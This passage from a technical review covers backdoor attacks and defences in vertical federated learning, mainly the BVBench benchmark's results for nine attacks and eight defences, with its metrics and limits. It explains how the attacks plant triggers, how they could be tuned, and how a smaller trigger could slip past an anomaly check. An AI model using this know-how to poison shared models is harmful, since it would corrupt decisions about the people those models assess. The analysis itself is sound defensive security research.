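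Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning*, propose GBD, which looks for triggered records at prediction time. It measures how strongly a record is tied to the target label and how differently the model responds to clean and triggered records. They report high detection accuracy on tabular and image data. VFLMonitor, another detector, examines the $k$ most likely classes according to each party. Zhao and colleagues found that its balance between detections and false alarms depends heavily on $k$, which an operator cannot tune without knowing which records carry triggers.

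General-purpose defences, which need less information, include gradient noise and gradient pruning (the compression that Bai and colleagues tested against label inference). The active party can also normalise the embeddings it receives, or randomly drop parts of them. In Cho and colleagues' tests, pruning the model and adding noise to embeddings mostly failed. Differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise, cut the success rate of Bai and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 20% when the attacker had to infer labels. When the attacker knew the labels and poisoned more records, the rate fell only from 99.8% to 64%.

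Zhao and colleagues object that all four specialised defences rely, explicitly or implicitly, on clean reference embeddings, which an active party cannot be sure of having. The objection fits UBD better than VFLIP, because Cho and colleagues train VFLIP's autoencoder on embeddings that include poisoned ones and require only that triggers rarely occur with other classes.

### One test bed for nine attacks and eight defences

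In August 2026 Zhao and colleagues released BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks and the eight defences above in the same system. Their paper is a preprint with no journal or conference listed, and no one seems to have published a reply or independent replication yet.

Most earlier experiments split images in half and gave each half to a different party. BVBench keeps CIFAR-10 for comparison and adds five datasets whose features divide naturally among parties. The last column gives the main-task score without an attack.

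| Dataset | Type of data | Parties | Classes | Records | Main-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small images | 2 | 10 | 60,000 | 76.5% |
| Satellite | Satellite images | 16 | 4 | 3,927 | 66.8% |
| KUHAR | Human activity | 2 | 18 | 20,750 | 62.9% |
| PTB-XL | Heart recordings | 3 | 5 | 16,244 | 43.9% |
| Vehicle | Vehicle sensors | 2 | 3 | 78,823 | 83.5% |
| NUS-WIDE | Image and text features | 5 | 2 | 269,648 | 78.4% |

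The main-task score is macro-F1 rather than accuracy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 combines the share of its records that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. If 60% of an insurer's customers are low-risk and the rest are high-risk, a model that labels everyone low-risk has an accuracy of 60%. Its F1 is 75% for low risk and 0% for high risk, so its macro-F1 is 37.5%.

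All systems train for 50 epochs with Adam, a common training algorithm, at a learning rate of 0.001, and use a two-layer top model. Each attack and defence mostly keeps the settings its designers recommended. Where these differ between datasets, Zhao and colleagues use the CIFAR-10 settings for every dataset.

### Attack success beside chance

BVBench computes the success rate for every possible target class and averages the results. It counts records that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect still scores above zero. For example, if a model assigns 50%, 30% and 20% of records to its three classes and the trigger changes nothing, the success rates for the three targets are also 50%, 30% and 20%, which average 33.3%. With $C$ classes, a trigger with no effect always scores $1/C$, even if some classes are much larger than others.

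Earlier sections described five of the nine attacks: VILLAIN by Bai and colleagues, LFBA by Shen and colleagues, HijackVFL by Qiu and colleagues, and two attacks called BadVFL, one by Xuan and colleagues and the other by Naseri and colleagues. Of the other four, BackSplitVFL, LMP and PMP put triggers in embeddings and start from records known to belong to the target class, while BAEVFL puts its trigger in the input and was designed for encrypted systems.

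| Attack | Trigger in | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chance* | – | *10.0%* | *25.0%* | *5.6%* | *20.0%* | *33.3%* | *50.0%* |
| BackSplitVFL | Embedding | 88.0% | 100% | 72.1% | 98.8% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| LMP | Embedding | 92.0% | 69.4% | 36.4% | 58.3% | 96.2% | 99.97% |
| PMP | Embedding | 49.6% | 29.8% | 42.5% | 32.9% | 90.6% | 94.3% |
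| HijackVFL | Embedding | 64.1% | 38.9% | 7.8% | 28.8% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| VILLAIN | Embedding | 10.0% | 15.1% | 0.04% | 26.3% | 40.9% | 55.3% |
| LFBA | Input | 26.3% | 21.1% | 7.9% | 78.4% | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| BadVFL (Xuan) | Input | 57.2% | 26.2% | 6.8% | 73.6% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| BAEVFL | Input | 68.1% | 27.5% | 5.6% | 27.9% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | Input | 15.5% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 20.4% | 36.6% | 49.9% |

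Zhao and colleagues conclude that no attack performs strongly on every dataset and that vertical backdoors are much less effective than earlier papers implied. The results for KUHAR and Satellite support this. On KUHAR, six of the nine attacks were no more than slightly better than chance. But six attacks exceeded 80% on both Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, and BackSplitVFL was well above chance on all six datasets.

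Only the three attacks that start from known target-class records worked on KUHAR, which suggests that finding such records was the main obstacle there. Some of the other attacks had success rates below chance, which a trigger with no effect could not explain. The attacker may have inferred the wrong labels and taught the model to associate the trigger with another class.

The averaging probably understates the attack by Naseri and colleagues, whose trigger targets a single source class, whereas BVBench counts records of every class.

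On CIFAR-10, only VILLAIN noticeably reduced the main-task score, from 76.5% to 71.5%. Losses were much larger on some other datasets. VILLAIN cut the score from 62.9% to 12.4% on KUHAR and from 43.9% to 26.2% on PTB-XL. Four other attacks lowered the KUHAR score by more than 20 points. On Satellite, the attack by Naseri and colleagues lowered the score from 66.8% to 53.4%, and BackSplitVFL, which had a perfect success rate, lowered it to 57.2%. An insurer that knows what accuracy to expect might notice such losses, but if a party poisoned the system from the start, the insurer would have no clean model for comparison. On Vehicle and NUS-WIDE, where six attacks succeeded, scores changed by less than one point.

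### Labels, classes and luck

Zhao and colleagues tested LFBA with labels of varying quality. On Vehicle, making the labels 20% worse could lower the attack's success rate by more than 25%. On Satellite, the attack failed even with perfect labels.

The experiments by Cho and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Xuan and colleagues succeeded 31% of the time when the attacker inferred labels and 98% when it knew them. However, the attacker that knew the labels also poisoned more records and began after 5 epochs instead of 20, so knowing the labels may not explain the whole difference.

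On Satellite, almost all attacks did best when they targeted the largest class. Part of this advantage may exist without any backdoor, because a model trained on uneven data tends to misclassify inputs as the largest class. When Zhao and colleagues used BackSplitVFL to plant a separate trigger for every class, the attack succeeded 100% of the time for the largest class and failed completely for the others.

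Results can also depend on when training stops. On Vehicle, BAEVFL's success rate fell from 100% to 0% within two epochs and returned to 100% two epochs later. Changing the random seed produced further swings. The attack's average of exactly 33.3% on Vehicle may therefore combine complete success on some targets with failure on others.

On Satellite, the success rate depended strongly on the number of parties. Triggers in embeddings generally did better than triggers in inputs, with both two and sixteen parties, probably because the bottom model can weaken an input trigger.

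Two attackers on NUS-WIDE substantially increased each other's success when they had the same target and reduced it when their targets differed. An insurer cannot rely on attackers interfering with each other, because two companies that both want their customers approved would have the same target even without conspiring.

### Effective attacks are easy to spot

Zhao and colleagues also measured how unusual triggered embeddings look. They take the largest absolute entry $r$ in an embedding and compare it with the same party's embeddings from training. If $F(r)$ is the share of those embeddings whose largest entry is no bigger than $r$, the stealthiness score is

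$$S=\min\big(1,\ 2(1-F(r))\big)$$

An embedding scores 1 if its largest entry is average-sized or smaller, but only 0.02 if that entry is larger than the largest entries of 99% of training embeddings.

The ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered embedding gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly. The ROC-AUC was close to 1 for attacks with high success rates and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. The score worked almost as well without the true labels, which the insurer lacks when it assesses a new applicant.

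BackSplitVFL, the most successful attack overall, caps the size of its triggered embeddings at the largest size found among clean ones. Hardly any clean embeddings are that large, so the triggered ones still stand out. VILLAIN scales its trigger to the typical variation in the embedding, which can also produce unusual values.

A check with a high ROC-AUC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. Suppose one in 1,000 applicants carries a trigger, and the insurer's check catches 99% of them while flagging 1% of honest applicants. Among 100,000 applicants, it would catch 99 of the 100 triggers but also flag 999 honest people. The check might be more useful during training, when repeated anomalies from one party would point to the culprit. None of the nine attacks was designed to evade this score, and an attacker who knew of it could choose a smaller trigger. Zhao and colleagues do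 not establish whether such an attack could remain effective.

### Defences under the same conditions

Each cell in the next table gives the main-task score on ordinary records, the attack success rate and the recovery score, in per cent. The recovery score is the macro-F1 on triggered records, measured against their true classes. An ideal defence would raise it to the main-task score. The figures are averages over all nine attacks and all target classes.

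| Defence | Satellite | KUHAR | PTB-XL | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64 / 37 / 48 | 63 / 20 / 27 | 42 / 49 / 28 | 84 / 74 / 36 | 78 / 83 / 49 |
| VFLIP | 19 / 31 / 18 | 0 / 6 / 0 | 5 / 24 / 7 | 22 / 34 / 21 | 42 / 50 / 42 |
| VFLMonitor | 56 / 31 / 50 | 26 / 7 / 16 | 25 / 25 / 19 | 63 / 29 / 32 | 77 / 60 / 73 |
| UBD | 66 / 36 / 42 | 51 / 22 / 28 | 40 / 50 / 24 | 83 / 72 / 32 | 77 / 72 / 59 |
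| GBD | 61 / 21 / 43 | 60 / 15 / 26 | 41 / 30 / 26 | 81 / 38 / 32 | 74 / 72 / 48 |
| Gradient pruning | 60 / 35 / 48 | 59 / 20 / 27 | 36 / 39 / 28 | 85 / 67 / 40 | 79 / 79 / 53 |
| Gradient noise | 41 / 34 / 32 | 41 / 16 / 22 | 14 / 24 / 13 | 83 / 57 / 54 | 76 / 54 / 72 |
| Embedding normalisation | 55 / 33 / 45 | 58 / 14 / 37 | 43 / 48 / 30 | 85 / 74 / 43 | 77 / 54 / 68 |
| Embedding dropout | 68 / 36 / 49 | 27 / 17 / 18 | 47 / 45 / 35 | 85 / 75 / 42 | 79 / 78 / 55 |

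The success rates without a defence match the averages of the nine attacks in the earlier table, but the main-task scores do not. On KUHAR, the main-task score averaged 46% across the nine attacks, whereas the defence table lists 63% without a defence. The paper does not explain the difference, so it is unclear how much a defence lowers the main-task score on that dataset.

Zhao and colleagues find that, across the five datasets taken together, no defence does all three of keeping the main-task score high, stopping the attacks and restoring correct predictions. Gradient noise came fairly close on NUS-WIDE, where attacks succeeded 54% of the time against a chance level of 50%, and the recovery score was only four points below the main-task score. VFLMonitor had a slightly higher recovery score on that dataset but stopped fewer attacks.

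GBD also looks better when compared with chance. On Vehicle, it reduced the attack's success rate from 74% to 38%, close to the chance level of 33%, while the main-task score fell by less than three points. The comparison is rough, because a detector that rejects records could push the rate below chance. GBD did little to restore correct predictions, but Yuan and colleagues designed it only to detect triggers. An insurer could send flagged applications to a human assessor instead of relying on the model.

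The results for VFLIP need a different explanation. On NUS-WIDE, the attack success rate under VFLIP was exactly 50%, and the main-task and recovery scores were both 41.94%. A system that gave every record the same class would produce this pattern, because attacks would always succeed for one target and never for the other, and triggers would make no difference. The figures for KUHAR and Vehicle are also close to what such a system would produce. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced the success rate to below 10% for attacks aimed at three of the classes but raised it for attacks aimed at the largest class, which would happen if the system assigned nearly every record to that class.

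VFLIP may therefore have broken the model instead of blocking the triggers. Cho and colleagues reported that it lowered accuracy by only a few points on their own five datasets, so the method may not transfer to the new data, or the benchmark's version may not reproduce it faithfully. Vehicle and KUHAR have only two parties, and with two parties the voting rule Cho and colleagues published can never discard an embedding. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report good detection by VFLIP on Vehicle, so they must have changed the rule or measured detection differently.

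UBD barely reduced the success rate on any dataset except NUS-WIDE, in sharp contrast to the results Chen and colleagues reported. UBD assumes a small cluster of poisoned records and a single target class, so it may not suit attacks that poison records in other ways. Averaging over nine attacks also makes defences look weaker, because some of the attacks did not work even without a defence. On Satellite, a defence that removed every backdoor but changed nothing else would lower the average only from 37% to about 25%.

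Most defences gave little protection when two attackers had the same target. When the attackers had different targets, VFLIP could suppress one backdoor and make the other more successful. The same pattern would appear if VFLIP pushed records towards one class.

### Does one configuration treat every attack fairly?

A common configuration prevents researchers from choosing conditions that favour their own method, but it can disadvantage an attack designed for other conditions. Bai and colleagues tuned VILLAIN for VGG16, an image classifier, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01. BVBench tested it on a ResNet-18 network trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, and its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 9.99%.

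Other groups have made the attack work. Cho and colleagues obtained 87% on CIFAR-10 with four parties and inferred labels. Chen and colleagues tuned it for their own experiments and averaged 99.8% over five runs with two parties and ResNet-18. The type of network and the number of parties therefore cannot explain why it failed in BVBench. Possible causes include the training algorithm, the share of poisoned records (5% in the tuned version), the top model and errors in the reimplementation. Zhao and colleagues say they contacted the original researchers whenever their results did not match, but they do not report the outcome.

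*Is the Trigger Essential?* also reported a success rate below 10% for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, after very inaccurate label inference. The four sets of experiments suggest that VILLAIN is powerful when its settings suit the system but can fail completely otherwise.

Changes from an attack's original test configuration cannot explain every poor result in BVBench. LFBA succeeded only 26% of the time on CIFAR-10, although Shen and colleagues had originally tested it with the same ResNet-18 network, Adam optimiser and learning rate. Their setup differed mainly in using a three-layer top model. BackSplitVFL did well in BVBench even though its designers had used a different network.

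Whether tuned or untuned results are more informative depends on the purpose of the test. A real attacker does not choose how the active party trains the top model and normally gets only one training run, so untuned results are closer to what an ordinary attacker could expect. But an attacker could tune the attack on similar public data before the collaboration begins, especially if the parties agree on the networks and training settings in advance, as Zhao and colleagues assume. Tuned results are therefore more useful to an insurer that wants to know the worst that could happen. Running each attack both with the common settings and after a fixed amount of tuning would separate weak attacks from badly tuned ones.

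BVBench covers only neural networks that assign each record to one class. It does not include the triggerless attack, *HASSLE* or *VTarbel*. *VTarbel* targets systems that have a detector and assumes an attacker with minimal knowledge. BVBench also leaves out Hu, Chen and Wang's defence in *FILTER*, which addresses attackers who know the labels well.

### Does a passive party know nothing about the task?

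Zhao and colleagues claim that no existing attack is feasible in practice, but their success rates don't support a claim that strong. The claim depends on their assumption that a passive party knows nothing about the task, since every published attack needs a record of the target class, labels for all classes, or access to the model's predictions.

An attacker in a small collaboration often knows at least what outcome it wants. A wearable maker, for example, can guess what an insurer wants to predict, and contracts may reveal more, because a company that lets others use its customers' health data has legal and commercial reasons to ask about the purpose. A bank that asks several firms for unspecified features might keep its purpose secret.

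Knowing the purpose does not give an attacker the labels, and the argument is stronger here. Shen and colleagues say that their attack needs neither task labels nor target-class samples, because gradients already reflect the meaning of the labels, but Zhao and colleagues say it requires knowledge of the target class. The two claims may concern different things. Gradients can show which records belong together, but an attacker also has to find out which group contains the low-risk customers.

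The workflow that Zhao and colleagues propose instead, with one trigger per group and observation after deployment, is consistent with their rule against *prior* knowledge but in tension with their rejection of attacks that use the top model's output probabilities. They argue that passive parties have no access to the top model. But the last stage of their own workflow requires a passive party to observe what happens to triggered queries, which gives it some access to the model's output, although an approval or refusal reveals less than a probability.

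In the insurance example, an accomplice could apply for a policy and tell the wearable maker the result. This would take only a few applications with two classes, but it might be impossible with 18 classes and predictions that have no visible consequences. Whether a passive party can carry out the attack therefore depends on what the active party does with its predictions.

The main table of attack results does not test the claim either, because Zhao and colleagues gave the attacks the knowledge that their designers had assumed. They do report that success rates fall significantly without such knowledge.

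The multi-target experiments are closer to the situation of an attacker without task knowledge, who has to plant a trigger for every group. In these experiments, BackSplitVFL worked only for the largest class. Zhao and colleagues count this as a failure, which it is for an attacker who wants a rare outcome. But if most of the insurer's customers are low-risk, the largest class is the one a dishonest wearable maker would want.
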